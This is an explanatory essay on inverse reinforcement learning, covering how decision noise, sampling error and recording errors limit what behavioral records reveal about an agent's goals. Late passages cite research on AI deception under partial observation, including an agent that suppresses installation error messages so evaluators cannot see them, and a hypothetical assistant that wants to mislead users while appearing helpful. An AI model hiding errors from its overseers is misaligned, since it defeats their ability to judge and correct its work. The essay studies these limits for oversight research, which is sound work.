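# How observation noise changes what behavioral evidence can reveal about model goals

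## Inferring a goal from behavior, and where noise enters

Goal inference is the attempt to work out an agent's goals from a record of its behavior. Economists have used it to estimate what Danish car owners value, so they could predict the effect of a lower tax on new cars. AI researchers use it when they offer a language model a choice of tasks and count which ones it takes. In machine learning, the formal version is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed behavior. The method can work at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of travelers' route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

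Most of this work assumes the record of behavior is accurate. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) includes this assumption in its definition of the problem, which requires every recorded sequence of actions to be "perfectly observed". Real records contain mistakes, for example when a sensor misreads a movement or a program files an answer under the wrong letter. If a few percent of the entries are wrong, does the observer simply need more entries, or does the problem itself change? A small example can introduce most of the terms needed to answer this.

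### An assistant with two options

Suppose a software assistant receives requests, some clear and some ambiguous. It can either answer a request, which closes it, or ask a clarifying question. If it asks, the user explains, the request becomes clear, and the assistant chooses again.

The *situation* (the technical literature says "state") is what the assistant faces when it chooses, here either "clear" or "ambiguous". Its *actions* are answering and asking. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks an action in each situation, such as "answer if clear, ask if ambiguous" or "ask 30 percent of the time, whatever arrives". A *reward function* assigns a number to each combination of situation and action, and formally represents a goal. For example, the reward might be 1 for answering a clear request, 0.4 for answering an ambiguous one (because the guess is often wrong), and -0.2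 for asking.

The setup also includes the probability of each next situation after each action, and a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Together, the situations, actions, probabilities, rewards and discount factor make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action.

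The *value* of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted reward that follows if the agent chooses as well as possible from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, asking about an ambiguous request is worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.7, because a clear request comes next and the assistant can answer it. Answering the ambiguous request at once is worth only 0.4. When the request is clear, answering is worth 1 and asking is worth 0.7. The best policy is therefore to ask when the request is ambiguous and answer when it is clear.

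Reinforcement learning runs in this direction, from rewards to a policy. IRL runs backwards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the set of possible answers, which in compact form is

K(E, π) = { R : π ∈ OPT(E, R) }

Here E is the environment (the MDP without its reward function), π is the agent's policy, and OPT(E, R) is the set of policies that collect the most reward under the reward function R. So K contains every reward function that makes the observed policy optimal. K usually has many members, even with perfect data. For example, if the assistant's penalty for asking had been 0.1 instead of 0.2, the optimal policy would have been the same.

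Real agents do not always take the best action, and many IRL methods allow for that by assuming a *Boltzmann-rational* agent. Such an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value, so that better actions are likelier but not certain. For an ambiguous request and β = 5,

P(ask) = exp(5 × 0.7) / [exp(5 × 0.7) + exp(5 × 0.4)] ≈ 0.82

At β = 0 the assistant chooses either option with equal probability, and as β grows, the probability that it chooses the better one approaches 1. For an agent of this kind, the condition in the formula for K becomes that R must imply the agent's actual choice probabilities. With a finite record, the analyst looks for an R that makes the recorded choices likely.

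### From goal to record

A user writes "fix the totals in my spreadsheet" without saying which of two sheets they mean, and the assistant asks which one. Later, an analyst opens a table where this exchange is recorded as "ambiguous, ask". Four steps separate the assistant's goal from the analyst's conclusion: a plan, a choice, a recording and an analysis. Something different can go wrong at each step.

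Planning depends on beliefs as well as on the goal. An assistant that mistakes an ambiguous request for a clear one will answer it, and that mistake does not come from its goal. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, try to separate beliefs from goals in a language model that moves through a text-drawn grid with a key and a locked door. They estimate the model's belief about its situation from its internal activations, estimate its values by IRL with the Boltzmann formula, and then check whether the action fits both. In three failures they examined, the model chose a blocked direction even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the direction was blocked. Someone who saw only the moves might infer that the model valued moving into walls. The record of those moves would still be accurate, because the failure happened inside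 the agent.

*Decision noise*, meaning randomness in the agent's own choices, enters at the next step. In a language model, the operator controls part of this noise through a setting called temperature. The model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks one token. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this formula matches a standard model in economics, in which a chooser adds a random shock to the value of each option and takes the higher total. Temperature sets the size of the shock, so it corresponds to 1/β. The paper's prompts offer two portfolios, for instance one with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent and another with 12 and 20, and ask for a single letter in reply. When the temperature is near zero,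 the model gives the same letter every time, and at higher temperatures its answers vary even though the underlying scores are the same.

Apparent decision noise can also come from the observer's missing information. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually assume a chooser who always takes the best option but knows things the observer does not. Suppose the assistant can see that the user has only one sheet open, but the analyst's table has no column for open sheets. The assistant's choices in the "ambiguous" rows will then look partly random, even if it never acts at random. Under suitable assumptions about the unseen information, this account gives the same choice formula as Boltzmann rationality.

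*Sampling variation* arises because the observer sees a limited number of choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task and then do the one they picked. They ran 30 trials for each pair of lengths, at temperature 1.0. In 30 trials, an assistant whose true chance of asking is 82 percent will ask about 25 times, but any count from 20 to 29 would be unremarkable. More trials reduce the typical error in the estimated share, from 7 percentage points after 30 trials to 0.7 after 3,000.

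The order in which a prompt lists the options can bias the count. Wang and colleagues observed that several models strongly favored one position, and estimated this bias as a separate term. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes the simpler remedy of asking each question in both orders and pooling the answers. A preference for the first option is a regularity in the agent's behavior, not decision noise or an error in the record, but it will look like random variation if the table omits the order.

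*Observation noise* enters at the recording step, when the record differs from what the agent did or from the situation it faced. *Mind the Gap* (2026) presents language models with moral dilemmas in which they may choose either action, call the two equal, or reply that it depends. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, then sorts each reply into one of those four categories. Any misclassification adds an error that the answering model did not make. For two-way choices, the *noise rate* η is the probability that the recorded choice is the opposite of the real one.

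Robotics has older cases. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, Shahryari and Doshi (2017) imagine an intruder who wants to learn a patrol robot's habits but must stay out of sight, and so listens to it. Loudness falls with the square of the distance, so the intruder can tell roughly where the robot is and which way it is heading, although background sound corrupts the reading. The robot knows its own location, but the intruder is uncertain, and Shahryari and Doshi describe that uncertainty by the probability of hearing each sound given the robot's true situation and action. A table that gives the probability of each record for each real event is called an *observation channel*. For the assistant's two actions, if errors are equally likely in both directions, the table contains only 1 − η for a correct record and η for a flipped one. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse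 RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) describes a robot that learns to sort onions by watching a person do it. The robot's view is unreliable and sometimes blocked, so some records are wrong and others are missing.

Unlike sampling variation, observation noise does not average out. If η is 5 percent, the assistant that asks 82 percent of the time will be recorded as asking in about 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.05 ≈ 79 percent of the rows, even after a million rows. An analyst who knows η can correct for the shift, but one who doesn't will get a very precise but wrong estimate of how often the assistant asks.

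The analysis can introduce errors even when every row of the table is correct. The analyst decides which rows to keep (*Mind the Gap* leaves out "equal" and "depends" when it ranks preferences) and which model of the agent to fit. An analyst who assumes β = 5 when the assistant's real β is 2 will misjudge how heavily the assistant weighs a wrong answer.

### Clean samples and exact policy access

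Researchers use the word "noiseless" for two kinds of evidence, and confusing them leads to errors. *Clean samples* are correctly recorded actions, each drawn once from the agent's policy, such as "ask, ask, answer, ask" from the assistant. *Exact policy access* means knowing the action probabilities themselves, with no sampling or recording error, such as the assistant's 0.82 probability of asking.

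Both kinds of evidence have been part of IRL from the beginning. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms take the entire policy as input, and the third uses a finite set of observed action sequences, which they call the more realistic case. Amin and Singh call these the "policy observation setting" and the "trajectory observation setting". With language models, the kind of evidence often depends on whether researchers have the model's weights. Buchanan and Foster could read the scores behind each choice directly from models with public weights. For proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they had to ask repeatedly and estimate, as one would with human subjects.

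The gap between exact access and clean samples is large. With exact access, an observer can distinguish an assistant that asks 82 percent of the time from one that asks 80 percent of the time in one look. With clean samples, the observer needs roughly 6,000 choices to do so with an error rate of about one in forty. The gap is wider for rare actions. Exact access reveals the probability of a one-in-a-billion action, but a million samples will almost certainly not include it. A theorem that assumes exact access can therefore leave open what an observer could learn from samples. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists a problem of this form. A procedure by Richens and Everitt recovers an agent's implicit model of causes and effects in its environment from unlimited exact queries to its policy, and Levine asks how many experiments would be enough if each query returned only a sampled action.

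Even someone with a model's weights cannot always compute how likely it is to take a given action. Buchanan and Foster restricted each model to a single output token, so one run of the model gives that token's probability. The agent that Okcu and colleagues studied writes out its reasoning before it moves. Its overall chance of going left is an average over all the reasoning it might have written, which nobody can list in full, so even its developer mostly has to rely on samples.

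### Three senses of "harder"

Noise can make it harder to infer a goal in three senses, and an argument about one of them settles little about the others.

A goal may stop being *identifiable*. A goal is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, ignoring differences the observer has declared irrelevant, such as the units of reward. Equivalently, any two goals that differ in a relevant way must imply different probabilities for the possible records. In the extreme case, η = 50 percent, every recorded choice is a fair coin flip whatever the assistant did, so even a billion rows carry no information about its choices.

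Observation noise may leave the goal identifiable but increase the data needed to infer it. Arora and Doshi call the number of recorded action sequences a method requires its *sample complexity*, and they distinguish it from computing time.

Finally, the data may be enough to identify the goal, but the computation may take too long. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) calls this the "possible-but-hard" regime. A standard example is a network of 10,000 people in which a coin flip decides whether each pair is acquainted, except that everyone in one secret group knows everyone else in it. Checking every possible group will find the secret one if it has somewhat more than about 27 members. The known fast methods need a group whose size grows with the square root of the network's size, here on the order of 100. Between those sizes, the data are enough to identify the group, but no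 one knows a practical way to do it. But the claim that a problem is hard usually rests on an assumption. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) explains that most proofs of this kind show that a fast method for the statistical problem would also solve some well-studied problem that computer scientists generally accept to be hard.

More data always takes more computing time, if only to read it, but computing time can also increase without more data, so the two need to be analyzed separately.

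To say how a cost grows, one has to say with what. Let n be the number of yes-or-no features that describe a situation. The assistant had one, whether the request is ambiguous. Add whether the user is in a hurry, whether the file is shared and whether a mistake could be undone, and n is 4, with 16 possible situations. At n = 50 there are about 10¹⁵. No observer will see the assistant in all of them, so inference has to rely on the goal depending on the features in some orderly way. (Arora and Doshi note that the time to solve an MDP is polynomial in the number of situations, which is little comfort when that number is itself exponential in n.)

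A cost is *polynomial* in n if it stays below some fixed power of n, up to a constant factor. It is *exponential* if it multiplies by a constant factor each time n goes up by one. At a billion steps per second, the difference looks like this:

| n | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 0.1 milliseconds | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
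| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 millisecond | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

On a machine a thousand times faster, the n³ method can handle ten times as many features, while the 2ⁿ method can handle only about ten more.

From here on, noise makes a problem *qualitatively harder* if a goal that was identifiable from clean samples no longer is, or if the data or computing time needed was polynomial in n and becomes more than polynomial. Growth such as 2 to the power √n qualifies, although it is slower than exponential, but an increase from 1,000 recorded choices to 100,000 does not. Because this definition concerns growth, it can mislead about difficulty at a particular size. At n = 100, 2 to the power √n is only 1,024, far below n³, while an algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps would run for about three thousand years at a billion steps per second.

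The definition also has to compare noisy samples with clean ones, because if a class of goals takes exponential time to infer even from clean samples, noise is not what makes it hard. The relevant goals are those that an observer can find quickly from clean samples but that nobody knows how to find quickly once a few percent of the entries are wrong. The best-known candidate is learning parity with noise, the task of recovering a hidden set of bits from sums modulo 2 when a fixed fraction of the sums are wrong.

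## What perfect observation of behavior reveals

If an analyst who knows the assistant's exact policy still cannot learn something about its goal, behavior alone cannot reveal it, even when recorded without noise.

### What a perfect optimizer leaves open

Suppose the assistant always takes the best action, so it asks when a request is ambiguous and answers when it is clear. Let x be its reward for answering a clear request, y its reward for answering an ambiguous one, and k its reward for asking. With a discount factor of 0.9, the policy is optimal exactly when

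k + 0.9x ≥ y  and  x ≥ k + 0.9x

The left-hand condition makes asking about an ambiguous request at least as good as guessing, and the right-hand one makes answering a clear request at least as good as asking needlessly. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the rewards that fit an optimal policy in any environment the same way, as the solutions to a list of linear inequalities. A range of rewards can satisfy such inequalities. If x is 1 and y is 0.4, for example, k can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.1, so the assistant behaves identically whether asking carries a substantial penalty or a small reward.

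Amin and Singh separate the harmless part of this ambiguity, which they call *representational* unidentifiability, from the rest. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes only the units and the zero point, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four situations describe the same goal. (For an assistant whose task ends when it answers, the number must still be added after the request closes, or longer conversations would earn more reward.) Amin and Singh also put constant reward functions in this category. These make every policy optimal, so they fit any behavior in any number of environments.

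The range for k is an example of what they call *experimental* unidentifiability, where two reward functions would lead to different behavior in some environments but not in the one the analyst observed. Observing the assistant in other environments can narrow the range. Suppose users reply to a clarifying question only some of the time, and the request otherwise stays ambiguous. An assistant with k = −0.2 stops asking when the reply rate falls below 44 percent, while one with k = −0.1 keeps asking until it falls below 26 percent.

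### Potential shaping

Some reward functions that fit the same policy describe goals that look quite different. *Potential shaping* constructs such functions by assigning each situation s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. For the assistant, Φ could be 1 for a clear request and 0 for an ambiguous or closed one.

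| Situation and action | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, ask | −0.2 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Ambiguous, answer | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.4 |
| Clear, answer | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Clear, ask | −0.2 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | −0.3 |

Under the original rewards, the assistant's goal is to give good answers, and it asks questions despite a penalty for doing so. Under the new rewards, its goal is to ask questions, and it gets no reward for answering a clear request. Yet under both sets of rewards, asking about an ambiguous request beats answering it by 0.3, and answering a clear request beats asking about it by 0.3.

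The policy stays the same because the shaping terms cancel. They add each situation's potential, suitably discounted, when the agent arrives there and subtract the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole run, only the starting situation's potential remains, and the agent's choices can't affect it.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy in this way. It also proved that any transformation beyond shaping and a change of units can make the agent behave suboptimally in some environment. More transformations preserve the optimal policy when there is only one known environment, as the range for k illustrates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set for each task.

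### What an agent's own randomness adds

Decision noise might seem to make matters worse, but with exact policy access it helps. A perfect optimizer that prefers A to B picks A every time, whether A is better by 0.01 or by 100. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks A more often the better A is, and the formula for its choices can be turned around:

value of A − value of B = (1/β) × ln [P(A) / P(B)]

If the agent picks A 73 percent of the time, the logarithm is ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, and the gap in value is about 1/β. The gap is about 2/β at 88 percent and about 3/β at 95 percent. The assistant with β = 5 asks about ambiguous requests 82 percent of the time, so its gap is about 0.3. If the analyst already knows that x is 1 and y is 0.4, then k must be −0.2, whereas the perfect optimizer's behavior was consistent with any value from −0.5 to 0.1.

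The benefit depends on how random the agent is. Suppose the analyst has 1,000 clean samples from the "ambiguous" situation instead of exact access. For an assistant with β = 5, the typical error in the estimated gap is about 0.02. With β = 0.5, the assistant chooses almost evenly and the error is about 0.13. With β = 50, it will almost certainly ask all 1,000 times, and the analyst can conclude only that the gap is probably above 0.12. An analyst working from samples therefore learns most about the gap when the agent's choices are moderately random.

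An agent's own mistakes reveal how much is at stake because they become rarer as the stakes rise. Errors in the record do not reveal this if the recording program has a fixed error rate, since it flips trivial and important choices equally often. Suppose an assistant picks A every time and a faulty program flips 27 percent of the entries. The table again has A in 73 percent of the rows, but an analyst who attributes the flipped entries to the assistant will infer a gap of 1/β when the real gap could be of any size.

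### Separating present from future reward

The gap between two actions combines what the agent gets now with what it expects later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much this mixture leaves open. Their agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, namely the entropy of its choices multiplied by a number λ. The best policy for such an "entropy-regularized" agent follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ, except that the value of an action now takes into account that the agent's later choices will be random too, and will earn the bonus. The reward functions that fit a policy π are then

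f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next situations. v(s) is the total the agent expects from situation s onward. The observer knows everything on the right side except v, and Cao and colleagues proved that v can be any function. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy.

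Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. With 10 situations and 5 actions, there are 50 rewards to find. The policy provides 40 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each situation sum to 1. The remaining 10 degrees of freedom are the values of v, one for each situation.

Any two reward functions that fit the behavior differ by a potential-shaping term, averaged over the possible next situations. The size of each gap is now known, so shaping is the only ambiguity left for this kind of agent. Returning a single reward function therefore requires choosing some v, even if the program's user doesn't realize it. Cao and colleagues point out that the popular maximum-entropy method implicitly treats v as constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent does not look ahead.

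Observing behavior at a second discount factor can separate present from future reward, and so distinguish goals that looked the same at 0.9. At a discount factor of 0.5, asking about an ambiguous request is worth −0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.3 under the assistant's original rewards, so a perfect optimizer would guess instead and collect 0.4. Under the shaped rewards in the table, it would still ask and collect 0.7.

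In general, suppose an observer knows the policies of two entropy-regularized agents that share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or in how their environments respond. Writing the formula for both agents and subtracting eliminates the unknown reward, leaving one linear equation in the two value functions for each combination of situation and action. If these equations determine either value function up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of environments *value-distinguishing*, and expect most pairs to qualify if the agents' actions have varied enough effects on what happens next.

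The assistant's small world does not qualify because no action in it ever leads to an ambiguous request. Adding 5 to the rewards for both asking and answering when a request is ambiguous would therefore never change a choice, at any discount factor. If some requests stayed ambiguous after a question went unanswered, the assistant's own choices could lead to an ambiguous request, and the extra 5 would matter.

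Cao and colleagues also tested the result on a randomly generated problem with 10 situations and 5 actions. Given only the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true ones. When they added the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the true rewards up to a constant from each of six random starting points, apart from small numerical errors. If the policies were estimated, accuracy would also depend on how much the linear equations magnify small errors.

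A known deadline can help identify an agent's reward, much as a second discount factor can. Just before the deadline, the agent's choices depend almost entirely on immediate rewards, while its earlier choices also reflect future ones. Cao and colleagues prove that these choices can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time and the agent's actions give it enough different routes through the situations.

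These results require the observer to know that the reward stayed the same while something else changed. They also assume that reward depends only on the situation and the action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lets reward depend on the next situation too, which can restore the ambiguity. Suppose the assistant's 0.7 for asking consists of −0.2 for the question and 0.9 when the request becomes clear. If users reply only 30 percent of the time, the assistant will get the 0.9 less often and will stop asking, just as it would under the original rewards. An assistant that got 0.7 for every question would keep asking. An observer who changes only the reply rate can therefore detect a reward for asking, but not a reward for requests becoming clear that is exactly offset by a penalty for closing them.

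### Goals and planners

All of this assumes the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that takes any reward function and outputs a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. The observer knows the policy exactly and wants to split it into a planner and a reward function.

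Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward and output the observed policy regardless. Behavior therefore does not exclude any reward function. For the assistant, possible accounts include:

- a planner that follows a fixed list of instructions, with a reward of zero for everything
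- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the assistant in fact does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that seeks the smallest immediate reward, with −1 for whatever the assistant does and 0 for anything else

Any sensible account of an assistant's behavior also has a mirror image, in which both the goals and the planning are reversed. The behavior of an assistant that wants to help its users and plans well equally fits one that wants to mislead them and plans so perversely that it always helps. Observing more environments does not separate the two accounts, because they make the same predictions everywhere. A 73 percent preference for A implies that A is better by 1/β only if the planner is Boltzmann-rational, since the same preference in the mirror-image planner implies that A is worse by 1/β.

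Most of the paper explains why preferring simple explanations does not resolve this ambiguity, as it usually would. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A planner and reward that explain a policy also generate it, so the shortest such pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Each pair in the list above adds only a few instructions to that program, so its length is close to the minimum. The mirror image of a sensible account differs from it by only two sign reversals, so the two are about equally short.

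The argument works only if the sensible account is clearly longer than the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and support this informally. A sensible account of a person has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and no one has found a simple procedure for deciding.

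A strong objection to the conjecture is that a sensible account may be long and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, since human behavior is itself complicated. If an agent plans toward a reward, a program that does the same may be the shortest description of its behavior. The list of instructions would then have to contain that program and would be slightly longer. A sensible account may also be short even if it is difficult to find.

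Another objection is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. One can split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in equally silly ways, for example with an empty beginning and a law that lists everything that ever happens. But the comparison is weaker for goals than for predictions. An observer who only wants to predict the agent in familiar conditions can use any split that fits, but one who wants to know the agent's goals needs the reward by itself, and an agent may contain no separate part that corresponds to it.

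The mirror image is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on the conjecture. Strictly preferring the shorter program might still rule it out for its extra minus signs, but the difference in length is so small that it could depend on the programming language used. Simplicity alone is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent wants something or its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They think people must already share some of these, since people often agree about what others want. Such assumptions can be simple. Boltzmann rationality is one, and it is enough to exclude the mirror image. One could also try to learn the planner in a separate step from the reward, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant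 practical difficulties when they tested this approach experimentally. Someone who knows how an AI system was built and trained can also use that non-behavioral evidence to choose a planner.

### Predicting behavior somewhere new

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment, because its choices there also depend on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that picks whatever should work best according to its internal model of cause and effect. The paper assumes that this model is accurate about the effects of every decision in the original environment, and that the observer sees each decision, the circumstances in which the agent made it and the resulting utility.

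The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, P and Q. Patients are of five equally common types. In the original environment, types 1 and 4 share a blood pressure level that the other types don't have. P works for two of the five types and Q for three, and the AI has this information. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug, which brings all of them to the blood pressure of types 1 and 4.

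Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on everything in the original environment but differ about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure the second drug would change. In one model, P would now work for 20 percent of patients and Q for 80 percent, so the AI would choose Q. In the other, P would work for 80 percent and Q for 40 percent, so it would choose P. No amount of past behavior reveals which model the AI has.

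They also prove that past behavior is enough to rule out a treatment if and only if the other treatment comes out ahead even under the least favorable beliefs about every patient whose blood pressure the drug would change. In the example, 40 percent of the original population already had the relevant blood pressure, and among them Q always worked and P worked half the time. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, Q could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 worse than P to 0.8 better, so the observer can rule out neither. If such patients had made up more than two-thirds of the original population, with the same success rates, the observer could have been sure that the AI would not choose P. Prediction is easier when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. Watching the agent in several environments can also tighten these bounds.

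If the observer and the AI know only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, past behavior rules out nothing. Bellot and colleagues prove this for any record of past behavior. Knowing something about the change can help. If the AI is moving to older patients, 90 percent of whom have the relevant blood pressure, the guaranteed limit on how much worse Q could seem falls from 1 to 0.55, which is still too loose to exclude either treatment.

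The limits also loosen when the observer does not see the agent's real utility. Suppose the agent pursues its own notion of health, and when the recorded measure indicates health, the two agree at least 90 percent of the time. In the original example with the second drug, Q could then seem worse by up to 0.64 and P by up to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, there are no limits. An observer who can intervene on the agent's environment may learn more about its internal model, but even perfectly accurate passive records do not close this gap.

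Measuring how much information noise removes requires comparing the noisy record with what a perfect record could have established. For that comparison, the analyst has to treat the planner as known, count rewards that differ only by units or shaping as the same goal, and not expect a perfect optimizer to reveal how strongly it prefers one action. The analyst also has to test predictions in conditions that the original evidence covers. Suppose 5 percent of the assistant's entries are wrong. A cleaner record of the same conversations would not help an analyst who cannot tell whether the assistant wants good answers or values asking for its own sake. But the errors may well be the reason if the analyst cannot tell whether the assistant asks more often when a file is shared.

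## When the noise is known, and what it costs in data

An analyst who knows that 5 percent of the entries are wrong can correct for it. The analyst might have learned the rate by checking a few thousand entries against the original conversations. The observation channel is then a known table of numbers, or matrix:

| | Program records "ask" | Program records "answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks | 0.95 | 0.05 |
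| Assistant answers | 0.05 | 0.95 |

This matrix turns the assistant's true action probabilities into the shares that the record will show in the long run. If p is the true probability of asking and q is the recorded share, then

q = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = (1 − 2η)p + η

For the assistant that asks 82 percent of the time, q is 0.788. Solving for p undoes the errors:

p = (q − η) / (1 − 2η)

and (0.788 − 0.05)/0.9 is 0.82 again.

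Survey researchers have used this formula since the 1960s, with noise they add on purpose. *A Comprehensive Survey on Local Differential Privacy Toward Data Statistics and Analysis* (2020) describes *randomized response*, in which each person privately flips a biased coin before answering "Are you a smoker?" On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they give the opposite answer. A single reply proves little about the person who gave it, but a researcher who knows the coin's bias can still work out the share of smokers.

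The formula corrects shares, not individual rows. The matrix that reverses the 5 percent channel contains the numbers 1.056 and −0.056, and a negative number can't be a probability, so randomly re-editing the rows can't restore the true ones. In a small sample, the formula can also give an impossible answer. If 4 of 100 rows are recorded as "ask", the estimated probability of asking is −1.1 percent, and the analyst would report zero.

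### Why the goal stays identifiable

The same reasoning covers any finite number of situations and actions. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, call a channel *reconstructible* if some matrix reverses it. Suppose two goals imply different probabilities for clean records, P and P′, and T is a reconstructible channel. Then the noisy probabilities TP and TP′ must also differ, because if they were equal, reversing T would make P and P′ equal. So unlimited noisy data can distinguish the same pairs of goals as unlimited clean data, and ambiguities such as potential shaping remain.

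For two-way choices this holds at any known noise rate except 50 percent, where the two rows of the matrix are identical. (Above 50 percent, the analyst can simply swap the labels.)

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, reach a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a person compares pairs of runs by an AI system and an algorithm infers what the person values. The goal here is the person's, and the errors affect what the person sees before choosing. The algorithm tries to recover the *return function*, which gives each possible sequence of situations its total discounted reward. Lang and colleagues say there is "noise in the observation kernel" when the possible views are the same as the possible sequences and the matrix that connects them is invertible. They prove that the person's choices then determine the return function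 up to an added constant, even if the algorithm never learns what the person saw on a given occasion. The result requires the person to be Boltzmann-rational and to form beliefs by Bayes' rule, without ruling out any sequence in advance. It also requires the algorithm to know the matrix, the person's beliefs and β.

In the paper's worked example, run a is worth −1 and run b is worth 2, and the evaluator mistakes each for the other a third of the time. The evaluator therefore expects a run that looks like a to be worth 0 and one that looks like b to be worth 1. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers a to b in 42 percent of comparisons, against 5 percent for someone with a clear view. The algorithm can work backwards from that 42 percent to infer that the evaluator prefers what looks like a to what looks like b 27 percent of the time. This implies a difference of 1 in expected reward, and so a difference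 of 3 in actual reward.

The definition does much of the work in this theorem, because it admits only errors that a matrix can reverse. Lang and colleagues also give a channel that fails the test even though each event has its own pattern of errors. Applied to an assistant that can ask, answer or refuse, it looks like this:

| | Records "ask" | Records "answer" | Records "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|
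| Assistant asks | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Assistant answers | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Assistant refuses | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The bottom row is the average of the other two, so an assistant that always refuses leaves the same record as one that asks half the time and answers half the time, however long the analyst watches. A second, independent recording of every choice would distinguish them, because "ask" would appear in both recordings for 14.1 percent of the first assistant's choices and 15.6 percent of the second's.

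### Merged entries

A record can also lose information permanently without containing any errors. Suppose the program files both answers and refusals under "closed". The analyst learns exactly how often the assistant either answered or refused, but not how often it did each. A record that labels the two separately but gets 45 percent of the labels wrong is better in this respect, because with enough data the analyst can correct for the errors.

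In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs a software package and can choose to suppress error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log either way, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the values they place on success with and without suppression. A reward function that assigns enormous value to success with suppressed errors fits the feedback as well as the true one, and an agent trained on it would learn to hide errors.

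Merging two events does not always hide the goal, because later events may distinguish them. If users usually repeat a request after a refusal, the entries that follow "closed" show roughly how many of the closed requests were refusals. Lang and colleagues construct such a case, in which two situations look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time, and the return function is still identifiable.

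### The price of the correction

Dividing by 1 − 2η to recover p also magnifies the random error in q. At a noise rate of 20 percent, an error of one percentage point in the recorded share becomes 1.7 points in the estimate of p. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so keeping the same accuracy takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many rows. That figure is exact for an action the agent takes half the time, and too low for others:

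| Noise rate | Extra data if p = 50%, equal to 1/(1 − 2η)² | Extra data if p = 82% | Extra data if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 7 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 4 times | 46 times |
| 45% | 100 times | 169 times | 2,500 times |

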